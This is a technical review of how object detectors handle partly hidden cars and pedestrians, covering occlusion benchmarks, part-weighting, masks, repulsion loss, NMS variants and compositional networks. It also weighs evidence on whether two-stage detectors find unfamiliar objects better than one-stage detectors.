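KITTI gives each labelled car or person one of four occlusion levels:

- 0: fully visible
- 1: partly hidden
- 2: largely hidden
- 3: unknown

KITTI's occlusion levels are annotators' judgements and don't correspond to exact percentages. The dataset records separately how much of an object lies outside the image. Its Easy test includes only fully visible objects, Moderate adds partly hidden ones, and Hard adds those that are difficult to see. Each harder test also allows more of an object to lie outside the image, and Moderate accepts smaller objects than Easy, so occlusion alone doesn't explain a lower score on a harder test.

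Artificial obstructions allow a more exact test. In *Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets* (2020), Wang, Sun and colleagues started with photos of unobstructed vehicles from the PASCAL3D+ dataset and pasted people, animals and plants from other photos over them, hiding 20–40%, 40–60% or 60–80% of each vehicle. They also covered different amounts of the area around each vehicle. The test used six classes of vehicle, including cars, aeroplanes and bicycles.

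A Faster R-CNN trained only on the unobstructed images was tested on finding the vehicle in each picture. A detection counted as correct if the model's highest-confidence box had the right class and an IoU above 0.5. The model scored 98.0% on unobstructed images. The table shows its scores on obstructed images, in per cent.

| Vehicle hidden | 0–20% of surroundings covered | 20–40% covered | 40–60% covered |
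|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40% | 88.8 | 85.8 | 83.6 |
| 40–60% | 72.9 | 66.0 | 60.7 |
| 60–80% | 46.3 | 36.1 | 27.0 |

In the bottom row, the score falls by 19 points although the share of the vehicle in view stays within the same range, so lost vehicle pixels can't explain the drop. The detector evidently also relies on the surroundings, such as the road under a car, and the pasted objects mislead it.

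Wang, Sun and colleagues then replaced parts of the detector to find out where it failed. In the hardest condition, they kept the region proposals but used a classifier that looks for separate vehicle parts and can ignore covered areas, which raised the score from 27.0% to 46.9%. Also replacing the region proposals with a method in which visible parts vote for the corners of the box raised it to 59.8%. Faster R-CNN therefore had trouble both recognising the vehicle and placing the box. On unobstructed vehicles, the new classifier alone scored 74.2%, much worse than Faster R-CNN, because it needed more precisely placed regions.

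Real obstructions had a similar effect to pasted ones, even though pasted objects have unnaturally sharp edges. On COCO photographs sorted into five levels of occlusion, Faster R-CNN's score fell from 81.7% at the lowest level to 24.6% at the highest. Training it on images with pasted obstructions raised the scores to 85.1% and 45.6%. This reduced the drop from 57 points to about 40, so a shortage of partly hidden objects in the training data explains part of the drop. These experiments date from 2020 and used an old backbone, so a current detector would probably score higher.

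### How a hidden car differs from a hidden person

A car's parts keep their positions relative to one another, so a detector that recognises a front wheel and a headlight can estimate fairly closely where the windscreen and rear wheel should be. A pedestrian's hidden arm or leg, however, could be in many positions. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) uses such regularity and reports that the spatial arrangement of parts helps a network identify the areas an obstruction covers.

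The shape of a car's box depends strongly on the viewpoint. A typical car is about 1.8 metres wide from behind and 4.5 metres long from the side, so its box can be two and a half times as wide in the side view. A standing pedestrian's box changes much less. When only the front of a car shows from behind a lorry, the detector has to estimate both the car's angle and its length. If the car is 180 pixels long in the image and the detector estimates 120, the overlap between the estimated and true boxes, measured as intersection over union (IoU), is at most 0.67. That would count as a match for a pedestrian, but KITTI's threshold for cars is 0.7, so the car counts as missed.

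The edge of the image often cuts off cars because they are long and often pass close to the camera. Such a car is only partly visible, like one behind a lorry, but there is no obstruction to add misleading features. If the benchmark trims true boxes to the image, the box is also easier to place, because the detector can end it at the image edge instead of estimating where the car ends.

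## How can detectors be built to handle occlusion, and how much does it help?

Researchers have changed nearly every step of a detector to find more people who are partly hidden. Some detectors give less weight to features from covered parts of the body. Others learn to keep the boxes of neighbouring people apart, or replace non-maximum suppression (NMS). In experiments that compare a detector with and without one of these complete methods, the method lowers MR^-2 for heavily hidden pedestrians by 3 to 9 points, from a starting level between 48% and 61%. Adding more hidden people to the training examples can help at least as much.

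Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are MR^-2 on CityPersons.

### Weighting body parts by visibility

When a parked car covers someone's legs, the car's features lower the person's score. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2018), in *Occlusion-aware R-CNN*, tried to reduce this effect with a modified Faster R-CNN called OR-CNN. After the proposal stage, OR-CNN processes each region in four steps:

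1. It divides the region into five body parts with fixed proportions.
2. It extracts a small grid of features from each part and another from the whole region.
3. A small network estimates a visibility score between 0 and 1 for each part.
4. It multiplies each part's features by that score and adds the results to the features of the whole region.

The combined features are therefore

F = F_whole + o₁F₁ + o₂F₂ + o₃F₃ + o₄F₄ + o₅F₅

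where F_j holds the features of part j and o_j is its visibility score. The visible boxes in the dataset supply the correct answers for training. A part counts as visible if more than half of it lies inside the person's visible box.

In an invented example, each set of features is a single number that measures evidence for a person. The whole region gives 0.5, the three upper parts give 1 each, and the two lower parts, which show a car, give −2 each. Without visibility scores, the total is −0.5. Weighting the upper parts by scores of 0.9 and the lower parts by scores of 0.1 raises the total to 2.8. The car still has some influence because the features of the whole region keep their full weight.

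Part weighting alone lowered the miss rate from 12.5% to 11.7% on Reasonable and from 54.5% to 53.0% on Heavy. ("Heavy" here includes everyone more than 35% hidden, even people more than 80% hidden.) When Zhang, Wen and colleagues set all visibility scores to 1, the improvement disappeared, so it came from the visibility estimates and not from the division into parts. The fixed proportions suit a standing person better than someone bending down, so the team planned to let the network estimate each part's position instead.

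### Learning where the visible body is

Pang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Mask-Guided Attention Network for Occluded Pedestrian Detection*, avoided fixed parts altogether. Their detector, MGAN, predicts a mask over the 7 by 7 grid of features in each region. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 in each cell, and the detector multiplies all the features in that cell by it:

new features = old features × mask

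If a car hides the bottom four rows, a good mask is close to 1 in the visible part of the top three rows and close to 0 elsewhere. Where the mask is 0.05, a strong response of 0.8 to a wheel shrinks to 0.04. To train the mask, Pang and colleagues treated every point inside the person's visible box as visible and every other point as hidden. More precise labels that trace the body's outline improved the Heavy score by only one point, so the boxes that many datasets already contain are nearly good enough.

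MGAN also gives hidden people more influence in training by adding a second penalty for low "person" scores, weighted by how much of the person is hidden. Together, the mask and this penalty lowered the miss rate from 13.8% to 11.5% on Reasonable and from 57.0% to 51.7% on Heavy. Most of the improvement on Heavy came from the mask, since the penalty alone lowered the miss rate only to 55.6%. The method improved detection of people of all sizes, but even among heavily hidden people more than 125 pixels tall, the miss rate was still 37.6%.

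He, Zhu and Yin (2020), in *Mutual-Supervised Feature Modulation Network for Occluded Pedestrian Detection*, argue that a mask leaves the detector with too little to work with. If only a head is visible, almost all of the region's features vanish. Their detector has one branch for the full body and another for the visible body, and training encourages the two to produce similar features for the same person. For each person, the penalty is

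loss = 1 − cos(v_full, v_visible)

where v_full and v_visible are the average features from the two branches. The cosine is 1 when the two sets of features have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. With only two features per branch, (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine of 0.6 and a loss of 0.4. Training reduces this loss by making the full-body features of a half-hidden person more like those of the visible half. At test time, the detector multiplies the scores from the two branches.

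Adding the visible-body branch lowered the Heavy miss rate from 47.9% to 44.8%, and adding the similarity penalty lowered it to 38.5%. MGAN scores 39.4% with the same backbone, image size and minimum visibility in training. On Caltech, the two methods are nearly equal, at 38.0% and 38.2%. One method suppresses features from the hidden area and the other keeps them as context, so these results don't show which approach is right.

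*PedHunter* (2019) uses heads instead of boxes around the visible part of each person. It trains the detector to also mark each person's head, which should help it learn features that remain in view when a low obstacle such as a car hides the legs.

### More hidden people in the training data

Developers often leave heavily hidden people out of the training data. Pang and colleagues trained their detector, MGAN, with different limits on how hidden a person could be, using images enlarged by 30%. Changing the limit had a larger effect than MGAN's design did.

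| Minimum visibility in training | Reasonable | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 10.3 | 49.6 |
| 0.50 | 9.9 | 45.4 |
| 0.30 | 10.5 | 39.4 |

Lowering the limit from 0.65 to 0.30 reduced the Heavy miss rate by 10.2 points and barely changed the result for Reasonable. The mask and the extra penalty together had reduced the Heavy miss rate by 5.3 points.

Published rankings can therefore be misleading. He and colleagues list their 38.5% beside 51.3% for OR-CNN and say that all the detectors used the same training examples. But according to Pang and colleagues, OR-CNN's training examples were at least 50% visible, while He and colleagues included people only 30% visible. Even their unmodified detector, at 47.9%, beats OR-CNN. The 9.4-point difference between that detector and their final version is a much better estimate of what their method adds.

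Developers who lack images of partly hidden people can make them. They cut an object such as a car bonnet out of one picture, paste it over part of a labelled person in another, and keep the label "person" and the full box. If the bonnet covers the lower half of a person 100 pixels tall, the visible box is 50 pixels tall and the visibility is 0.5. The original picture shows the same person unobstructed, so the two versions could also serve as a pair for a similarity penalty. In the vehicle experiments described earlier, training with pasted obstructions raised Faster R-CNN's score by 21 points at the highest occlusion level and slightly at the lowest.

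Pasting too much over a person creates a different problem, because the detector can learn to treat the covering object as evidence of a person. Suppose a car covers someone completely but the region is still labeled "person". The invented detector from the clothing example, with its weight of −1 for car parts, gives this region a score of 0.02. The correct score according to the label is 1, so a single large training step raises the weight for car parts from −1 to about −0.02. The detector has then nearly stopped treating a car as evidence against a person, and more such examples would lead it to report people wherever there are cars. Developers can prevent this by marking people as "ignore" regions when too little of them is visible.

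Unobstructed examples are still useful. In the grocery experiment by King and colleagues, YOLOv3 found 51.1% of partly hidden items after training on unobstructed ones, 70.3% after training on partly hidden ones, and 79.2% after training on both. The mixture may have done better partly because it contained more images.

### Keeping boxes apart in a crowd

Covered features are only part of the problem in a crowd. In *Repulsion Loss*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2017) counted the Reasonable pedestrians that a Faster R-CNN missed. About 60% of them were at least 10% hidden, and nearly 60% of those overlapped another pedestrian, so crowding was involved in more than a third of all misses. Lowering the confidence threshold did little for these people. As the number of false alarms rose from 100 to 500, crowding's share of the remaining occlusion misses grew from 61% to 69%.

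Ordinary training penalises a predicted box only for its distance from the person it belongs to. A box that drifts towards a neighbour gets the same penalty as one that drifts the same distance towards an empty pavement, although the first is much more likely to fall victim to NMS. Wang, Xiao and colleagues therefore added two further penalties:

L = L_attraction + 0.5 × L_neighbour + 0.5 × L_boxes

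The attraction term is the ordinary penalty. The neighbour term grows as the predicted box covers more of someone else's true box:

L_neighbour = −ln(1 − overlap area / area of the neighbour's true box)

In the earlier example, two people have boxes of 40 by 100 pixels, offset horizontally by 12 pixels. A perfect box around one person covers 70% of the other's box, which gives a penalty of 1.20. If the box drifts 6 pixels towards the neighbour, it covers 85% and the penalty rises to 1.90. The last term, L_boxes, works similarly but penalises overlap between predicted boxes that belong to different people.

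Even the perfect box has a penalty of 1.20, so training could lower the total by moving it slightly away from the neighbour and off its own target. The weights have to balance the push away from the neighbour against the pull towards the target. With a weight of 0.5 on each added term, the miss rate on the Reasonable subset was 13.2%, but it rose to 13.9% with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and to 14.1% with 0.7 and 0.3.

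OR-CNN avoids this conflict with a different penalty, called aggregation loss, which compares the average of all the boxes assigned to a person with that person's true box and ignores the neighbours. The table shows both methods, each with its own baseline detector. Heavy again includes everyone more than 35% hidden.

| Training method | Reasonable, before and after | Heavy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
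| Repulsion loss | 14.6 → 13.2 | 60.6 → 56.9 |
| Aggregation loss | 12.5 → 11.4 | 54.5 → 52.6 |

Both methods also made the detector less sensitive to the overlap limit in NMS. They affect only training, so they don't slow down the finished detector.

In a crowd, a candidate box may overlap several people, so it can also be unclear which person the detector should learn to fit it to. *Variational Pedestrian Detection* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that shifts its candidate boxes at random during training to try different pairings of boxes and people. Unlike MGAN, it doesn't need training images labelled with boxes around the visible part of each person.

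### Softer and better-informed NMS

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) would cause misses even if the rest of the detector were perfect. In *NMS by Representative Region*, Huang, Ge and colleagues (2020) ran NMS on the true boxes of the 99,481 people in CrowdHuman's validation images. With the usual overlap limit of 0.5, it deleted 9,249 of the boxes, or 9.3%. Raising the limit to 0.7 reduced the loss to about 1%, but with a real detector, a limit that high leaves many duplicate boxes.

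Soft-NMS, from Bodla, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Soft-NMS*, lowers the score of an overlapping box instead of deleting the box. One version multiplies the score by (1 − IoU) once the overlap reaches a set limit. The other uses a smooth curve for all boxes:

new score = old score × e^(−IoU² / σ)

In the earlier example, the rear person's box overlaps the front person's box with an IoU of 0.54. If the rear person's box has a score of 0.80, the first version lowers it to 0.37, and the second lowers it to 0.45 with σ set to 0.5. Both scores are below a confidence threshold of 0.5, so a system with that threshold still misses the rear person. Soft-NMS helps only if the system can use boxes with lower scores, but the system would then also keep a duplicate box with the same score and overlap.

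Soft-NMS requires no retraining. It raised Faster R-CNN's AP on COCO from 24.4 to 25.5, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. On another photo dataset, PASCAL VOC, the AP for people rose from 38.2 to 42.3 with the first version. Neither result separates hidden people from visible ones.

Other methods raise the overlap limit only where people stand close together. The detector estimates how crowded each place is, and NMS adjusts its limit accordingly. *Density-based Object Detection in Crowded Scenes* (2025) uses the rule

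limit = 0.5 + 0.3 × density

where density runs from 0 to 1. At a density of 0.5, the limit is 0.65, so the rear person's box survives, but so does any duplicate with an IoU below 0.65. *Attribute-aware Pedestrian Detection in a Crowd* (2019) and *NOH-NMS* (2020) both point out that density-based limits can add false alarms in this way. NOH-NMS therefore also takes into account whether there is another person nearby. The 2025 rule has a further weakness on quiet streets. It rescales the densities within each image, so the densest spot always gets the limit of 0.8, even if only a few people are in view.

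Huang and colleagues' detector predicts a full box and a visible box for each person. NMS measures the overlap between the visible boxes instead of the full boxes, then keeps or deletes the corresponding full boxes. In the example, the rear person is visible only in a strip 12 pixels wide, which doesn't overlap the front person's visible box. NMS therefore keeps both full boxes, and each can match the benchmark's. Duplicate detections of the same person have similar visible boxes, so NMS still removes them.

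On CrowdHuman, this change alone raised recall from 88.6% to 93.3%. MR^-2 improved much less, from 44.2% to 43.4%. Most of the additional people it detected probably had low scores, and low-scoring detections count for little at the false-alarm levels used in MR^-2. The method also depends on accurate visible boxes.

NMS can also be part of training. *NMS-Loss* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2021) runs it on the detector's output and penalises two kinds of mistake. When a duplicate survives, a "pull" penalty moves it closer to the other box on the same person, so that NMS will delete it next time. When NMS deletes a correct box around a different person, a "push" penalty moves the two boxes apart. The detector reached miss rates of 10.1% on CityPersons and 5.9% on Caltech, though these overall figures don't show how well it detects heavily hidden people.

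### Detectors that need no NMS

Detectors in the DETR family, whose queries each return one object or "nothing", learn not to produce duplicates in the first place. During training, an algorithm pairs every true person with exactly one query, choosing the pairs with the lowest total cost:

total cost = Σ cost(person i, query paired with i)

The cost is low when a query has a high score for "person" and its box fits well. Suppose two people overlap and three queries respond:

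| | Query A | Query B | Query C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front person | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rear person | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The pairing with the lowest total, 0.5, matches A with the front person and B with the rear person. Training then improves the boxes from A and B. Query C also fits the front person fairly well, but its target is now "nothing", so training lowers its score. The queries exchange information inside the network, so one can produce a low score when another has already detected the same person.

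A trained detector of this kind can therefore keep two boxes with an IoU of 0.54, or even 0.8, if it recognises two people. It can still miss someone whose visible part gives too little evidence. Its queries may also fail to separate two people who look alike and overlap almost completely. Removing NMS helps most in crowds and does little for a lone pedestrian behind a van.

### Compositional networks for vehicles

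Unlike the pedestrian detectors above, compositional networks explicitly model what an obstruction looks like. The version that Wang, Sun and colleagues tested on partly hidden vehicles in 2020 learns which features to expect at each position on a car. For each cell of the image, it then compares two explanations: the cell shows either the expected part of the car or something in front of it.

In simplified form, the evidence in a cell is

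r = ln(probability of the features if the car is visible there / probability if something covers it)

An ordinary classifier effectively adds up this evidence from all the cells, including those that count against a car. A compositional network replaces negative values with roughly zero because it treats those cells as obstructed. Suppose a car occupies ten cells. Four are visible and contribute +2 each, and six are hidden by a hedge and contribute −3 each. The ordinary classifier's total is −10, while the compositional network's is about +8.

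This tolerance also makes the network less discriminating. A garage wall with two round windows might match the expected wheels in four cells and nothing in the other six, and it would get the same +8. King and colleagues note that compositional networks are worse than ordinary ones at telling unobstructed objects apart.

The network finds the vehicle's box by voting, a method that Cheng, Aslanov and Kanjo (2026) summarise in *Tiny Collaborative Inference for Occlusion-Robust Object Detection*. From each part it recognises, the network predicts where the centre and edges of the object should be. On a car 180 pixels long that faces left, the headlight might be 85 pixels to the left of the centre and the front wheel 50 pixels. A headlight at position 100 and a wheel at position 135 then both give a centre at 185. Because these predictions agree, the network can place the whole box, from 95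 to 275, even if a lorry hides everything behind the front door.

Wang, Sun and colleagues also separated the car's features from those of its surroundings. An ordinary detector learns the two together. In the compositional network, a fixed weight controls how much the surroundings count, and a lower weight limits how much detection suffers when something covers the surroundings.

In the hardest condition of the vehicle test described earlier, these changes raised the score by almost 33 points. That is a much larger gain than any of the pedestrian methods achieved, but the task was easier because each picture had one main vehicle. Without the voting step, the compositional classifier did much worse than Faster R-CNN on unobstructed vehicles. Part-based models also take more computation, which, according to King and colleagues, makes them less than ideal for real-time detection.

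### Using the scene to fill in what is hidden

People can often guess what a half-hidden object is from where it is. King and colleagues built this into a detector by recording how often each kind of object appears in each kind of scene. A separate network identifies the scene, and the system then chooses the class with the highest value of

P(class | box) × P(class | scene)

The left-hand factor is the detector's score, and the right-hand factor comes from the training images. For example, in the grocery dataset, 20.6% of the objects in cupboards are chowder and none are Diet Coke. If the detector gives a box in a cupboard a score of 0.6 for Diet Coke and 0.3 for chowder, the products are 0 and 0.06, so the system labels the box "chowder".

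With YOLOv3 trained only on unobstructed groceries, this correction raised the share of correct answers from 51.1% to 57.4%. The gain was only 1.9 points when the training images also included obstructed items. On a dataset of litter, the correction lowered the score from 29.7% to 28.6%. The scenes in that dataset give little information about the type of litter. Plastic bags, for instance, make up 25% to 32% of the litter whether it lies on pavement, vegetation or sand.

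King and colleagues also trained a separate detector for each kind of scene, which worked better. The score rose from 70.3% to 85.5% on groceries and from 29.7% to 37.9% on litter. With both methods, the remaining errors were more often confusions between objects that belong in the same scene.

The multiplication rule in its simple form would be dangerous on a road. If the training images contained no pedestrians on motorways, a driver who had got out of a broken-down car would score zero, however clearly they appeared in the image. Adding a small minimum probability for every class would prevent the zero, but the detector would still be biased against people in unexpected places.

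Context can also produce people who are not there. The invented pedestrian detector gives 0.38 to a person whom a parked car hides from the waist down, and 0.18 to a round sign that resembles a head. Suppose it gets a bonus for any box beside a row of parked cars, where pedestrians often appear:

| Bonus added to the sum | Person behind the car | Round sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
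| 2 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

A bonus of 1 is enough to detect the person, but a bonus of 2 also makes the detector mistake the sign for a person, which could cause a car to brake unnecessarily. The bonus adds no information about what is in the box, so it can't help the detector tell the person from the sign. The same risk applies to networks that learn context without an explicit rule, including the one from He and colleagues, which is designed to keep features from the hidden area.

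### Do the gains carry over to other datasets?

Some methods still help after retraining on different images. Repulsion loss reduced the miss rate on Caltech's Reasonable subset from 5.6% to 5.0%. On PASCAL VOC, which has 20 object classes, its neighbour term raised the average AP for overlapping objects from 38.7 to 40.8 but barely changed the overall result, as expected of a method that specifically helps in crowds.

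The context-aware compositional network did not carry over well to groceries. When King and colleagues trained it on unobstructed items and tested it on partly hidden ones, it found only 8.9% of them, compared with 51.1% for an ordinary YOLOv3. They suggest that it can handle a single object behind an obstruction but not a crowded scene. A street with parked cars and several pedestrians is more like the crowded scene.

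There is much less evidence on whether a trained detector keeps its advantage on unfamiliar streets. Zhang, Wen and colleagues trained OR-CNN on CityPersons and tested it without further training on ETH, an older set of street videos. Its miss rate was 24.5%, compared with the previous best of 30.2%. But they didn't test the same detector without part weighting and aggregation loss, so the improvement may come from the training images or other parts of the design. Detectors tailored to one benchmark often transfer poorly, so methods that rely on fixed body proportions or one dataset's crowd densities could well help less elsewhere.

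Better general-purpose detectors have also caught up with some of the specialised ones. Cascade R-CNN, which has no special mechanism for occlusion, scores 37.1% on the Heavy subset of CityPersons, slightly better than MGAN and the detector from He and colleagues. Both use VGG-16, an older backbone, so their methods might still improve a modern detector. On Caltech's Heavy subset, both score about 38%, far better than Cascade R-CNN's 55.3%. But they had trained on CityPersons before Caltech, while Cascade R-CNN had trained only on Caltech, so more varied training data may explain much of that lead.

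Researchers could separate these explanations by training Cascade R-CNN twice on CrowdHuman, which has both full and visible boxes, once with a visibility mask and once without. Both training sets would contain the same hidden people. Testing both versions on the Heavy subsets of CityPersons and Caltech would show how much the mask itself helps on unfamiliar streets.

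## Do two-stage detectors cope better with new objects than one-stage detectors?

There is only weak evidence that two-stage detectors cope better with new objects. In one controlled comparison, a two-stage detector was slightly better at finding objects from unlabelled categories, but one-stage detectors did better in other experiments. None of these experiments tested detectors on people in unusual clothes. The backbone, the training data and the image size often affect the results more than the number of stages does.

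### The claim about clothing and dark areas

In 2020, a German university team compared YOLOv3, a one-stage detector, with Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, on a small automated car it had built for the Shell Eco-marathon, a contest for energy-efficient vehicles. The team reported that Faster R-CNN coped much better with new instances. YOLOv3 had trouble with people wearing colours that were new to it and with vehicles in darker areas, while Faster R-CNN usually did not.

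The team trained both detectors on public driving images, mainly KITTI, and adapted them with some images from its own car. It then ran them on video from the car's camera. Nobody had labelled the people and vehicles in that video, so the team couldn't count misses. It published sample images and these ratings:

| | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Images per second | 9–10 | 4–5 |
| Vehicles | ++ | ++ |
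| Pedestrians | − | + |
| Large objects | + | ++ |
| Small objects | + | − |

The ratings don't cover clothing colour or darkness, so the claim rests on the team's impression of the video. The detectors also differed in ways other than the number of stages, and any of these differences could have affected the results. YOLOv3 used a Darknet-53 backbone, while Faster R-CNN used ResNet-101. The team also cropped the live images for YOLOv3 to match the shape of its training images, but didn't do this for Faster R-CNN. The team preferred YOLOv3 for the car because it was faster and found distant objects better.

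### How the two designs work

Faster R-CNN's first stage, the region proposal network, scores anchors only as "object" or "background". In training, an anchor that fits any labelled object, whether a person or a car, counts as "object". The network therefore learns features that many classes share, such as a closed outline or a contrast with the surroundings. Objects from unlabelled classes may have these features too.

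The second stage classifies a small grid of features from each proposed region. These features are hard to extract accurately because a region's edges rarely line up with the cells of the feature map. The original Faster R-CNN rounded the edges to whole cells. If each cell covers 16 pixels, a region that starts at pixel 103 starts 6.44 cells from the left. Rounding to 6 moves that edge by 7 pixels, which is more than a sixth of the width of a pedestrian 40 pixels wide.

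A later method, RoI Align, avoids rounding by interpolating between cells. If a feature is 0.2 in one cell and 0.8 in the next, its value 0.44 of the way across is

0.56 × 0.2 + 0.44 × 0.8 = 0.46

RoI Align does this in both directions at several points in each grid cell. If the proposal fits well, a standing person's head ends up near the top of the grid and the feet near the bottom, wherever the person is in the image, so the second classifier receives the person's features in roughly the same arrangement each time.

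A one-stage detector makes its predictions directly from the feature map. In FCOS, for example, every location outputs a score for each class and four distances, to the left, right, top and bottom of the object's box. It also estimates how central the location is within the box:

centerness = √( min(l, r) / max(l, r) × min(t, b) / max(t, b) )

Here l, r, t and b are the four distances. A location 10 pixels from the left edge, 30 from the right and halfway down has a centerness of 0.58. FCOS multiplies the class score by this value, so a "person" score of 0.9 becomes 0.52. Boxes predicted from the edge of an object therefore rank lower. YOLOv3 instead predicts boxes from anchors, on three feature maps with different cell sizes. Like two-stage detectors, it scores whether a box contains an object separately from which class the object belongs to.

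A two-stage detector can still miss an unusual person if its second stage doesn't recognise them as a person. Suppose the first stage proposes boxes for 99% of people in strange clothes, but the second stage scores only 70% of those people above the threshold. The detector then finds about 69% of all the people in strange clothes. Perfect proposals would raise this only to 70%.

### Finding categories that nobody labelled

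The best evidence for two-stage detectors comes from tests on new categories. In *What leads to generalization of object proposals?*, Wang, Mahajan and Ramanathan (2020) trained the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN and the one-stage detector RetinaNet on 70 of COCO's 80 classes. Both used a ResNet-50 backbone. They then measured how well each detector's boxes fitted objects from the other 10 classes, ignoring the predicted class.

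The measure was average recall (AR) with up to 100 boxes per image, which is the share of labelled objects that the boxes match, averaged over a range of IoU thresholds. RetinaNet scored 3.5 points lower than Faster R-CNN on the unseen classes, but it also scored 2.4 points lower on the classes it had trained on. Only the remaining 1.1 points can reflect a difference in how the detectors handle new categories. There were only 10 unseen classes, so choosing different ones could easily change a gap of that size.

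The second stage contributed a lot to Faster R-CNN's result. On the larger Open Images dataset, with 50 unseen classes, the complete detector had an average recall of 69.4, compared with 55.0 for its region proposal network alone. In a separate test on COCO, with 1,000 boxes allowed per image, the proposal network did almost as well as the complete detector at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and fell behind only at stricter thresholds. The second stage's main benefit on COCO was a better-fitting box, which matters less for pedestrian benchmarks with a threshold of 0.5.

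The training data also affected how well the detector found new objects. When Wang and colleagues relabelled every training object as "object", Faster R-CNN's AR on unseen Open Images classes fell by 2.5 points. In another experiment, they removed all vehicles from the training data, and recall for vehicles dropped sharply. Removing animals reduced recall less, probably because the remaining images included toy animals. The detector seems to find new categories mainly when they resemble something in the training data.

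In *Open-Vocabulary Object Detection via Vision and Language Knowledge Distillation*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2021) found a similarly small loss on new categories. They trained a region proposal network with and without labels for 337 rare categories of everyday objects. With 100 proposals per image, its average recall on those categories was 39.3 without the labels and 41.1 with them. However, rare categories have few training examples, so adding their labels could not have helped much. The experiment also did not include a one-stage detector.

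### Why training can suppress unlabelled objects

Wang and colleagues attribute RetinaNet's larger loss on new categories to its training rule, called focal loss. A one-stage detector produces a huge number of background boxes, most of them easy to recognise. Focal loss prevents these from dominating the training by giving little weight to boxes that the detector already classifies well. Leaving out a constant factor, the loss for a background box is

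loss = (1 − p)² × (−ln p)

where p is the probability the detector gives to "background". Suppose a training image shows a deer that nobody labelled. Training treats the deer as background, but the detector has learned what objects generally look like and gives "background" a probability of only 0.1.

| Box | p | Ordinary loss, −ln p | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain road | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
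| Unlabelled deer | 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.87 |

If the image has 100,000 boxes like the one on plain road and one box on the deer, the deer box accounts for about 0.2% of the total ordinary loss but 95% of the focal loss. Training with focal loss therefore mainly lowers the deer's object score.

Faster R-CNN instead trains its second stage on a random sample of at most 512 proposals per image, which may leave the deer out. This protection is only partial, because if five of 2,000 proposals cover the deer, a random sample of 500 will include about one of them on average.

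The focal loss explanation is plausible, but the COCO comparison didn't test it directly. Wang and colleagues had removed training images that showed both seen and unseen classes, so RetinaNet could hardly have learned to treat the unseen test classes as background. The effect would have to come from other unlabelled objects in the training images. Training on those objects as background might have led RetinaNet to suppress unfamiliar objects in general.

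An experiment on EuroCity Persons supports part of the explanation. Braun and colleagues deleted a quarter of the labelled boxes from the training data, so that some pedestrians became background. They tested two versions of R-FCN, a two-stage detector, one of which used hard example mining. This method trains on the boxes with the highest loss, so it has a similar effect to focal loss. Deleting the labels raised the miss rate by 3.0 points with hard example mining (from 12.1% to 15.1%) and by 1.7 points without it (from 12.2% to 13.9%).

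Missing labels therefore do more harm when a detector concentrates on difficult boxes, but two-stage detectors can do this too. The explanation also doesn't fit YOLOv3, the detector in the 2020 claim, because Braun and colleagues list it as not using hard example mining.

More importantly, the problem concerns objects that nobody labelled. Focal loss should help if an unusually dressed person appears in the training images with a "person" label. Suppose a detector gives "person" a probability p of 0.40 for someone in a patterned cape and 0.88 for someone in ordinary clothes, as in the earlier clothing example. The ordinary loss is about 7 times as high for the person in the cape, while the focal loss is about 180 times as high. Focal loss therefore gives the person in the cape much more relative weight in training. If no such clothes appear in the training images, the detector can't learn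 about them directly from either loss.

### One-stage detectors that find new categories

Other experiments contradict the idea that one-stage detectors are worse at finding new categories. Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues (2020) compared Faster R-CNN with the one-stage detector SSD in *Class-agnostic Object Detection*. They trained both on 17 of the 20 classes in PASCAL VOC, withholding cows, boats and television monitors, and then tested them on these three classes and 60 more from COCO. In a separate experiment, they trained on COCO and tested on other classes from Open Images. The table shows the percentage of objects from unseen classes that the detectors found at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with up to 1,000 boxes per image.

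| Unseen objects | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|
| Three PASCAL VOC classes | 54.5 | 66.3 |
| 60 COCO classes | 12.4 | 15.6 |
| Open Images classes | 17.0 | 19.9 |

SSD, a one-stage detector, did better than the two-stage Faster R-CNN in all three tests, although it uses hard example mining and had an older backbone (VGG-16, compared with ResNet-50). They did almost equally well on cows, which resemble other animals in the training data. SSD found 58.8% of television monitors, and Faster R-CNN found 36.3%.

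These figures don't reflect false alarms, and a limit of 1,000 boxes favours a detector that returns many doubtful ones. An automated car couldn't brake for every doubtful box. The IoU threshold was also looser than in the comparison with RetinaNet, so the second stage's better-fitting boxes gave two-stage detectors less of an advantage.

Konan, Liang and Yin (2022), in *Extending One-Stage Detection with Open-World Proposals*, tried to improve FCOS's ability to find new categories. They trained it on 20 COCO classes and tested it on the other 60. When FCOS ranked its boxes by centerness alone, its AR with 100 boxes was 25.5. The team then made three changes:

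- FCOS ranked each box by its estimated IoU with the true box, instead of by how central its location was.
- Training set the target to zero for boxes with an IoU below 0.3, so that the detector saw more clearly bad examples.
- The part that estimated the IoU also received the predicted box.

Together, these changes raised the AR to 31.3. A two-stage detector designed for the same task, the Object Localization Network (OLN), reached 32.7.

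Neither detector had to identify classes in that test, but a car's detector usually does. When training also included classification, OLN's AR on new categories fell from 32.7 to 26.5. The AR of a slightly simpler version of the modified FCOS fell from 30.2 to 27.8, which put it ahead. Konan and colleagues suggest that FCOS lost less because it predicts classes and boxes in separate branches, so learning the known classes interferes less with finding objects. They took OLN's figures from the OLN paper, so some of the difference may come from the training set-up.

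Redmon and colleagues also reported that the original YOLO transferred well from photographs to artwork. They compared it with R-CNN, a two-stage ancestor of Faster R-CNN that relied on a separate program for its proposals. Paintings are also a new domain, so the result is weak evidence of how well either detector would find a person in an unusual coat on a familiar street.

### Does realigning the features help?

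Hasan and colleagues suggest that RoI Align partly explains why Cascade R-CNN, a two-stage detector, usually transfers better than CSP, a one-stage detector. They argue that aligned features help the detector place boxes precisely on unfamiliar streets, especially around small and partly hidden people.

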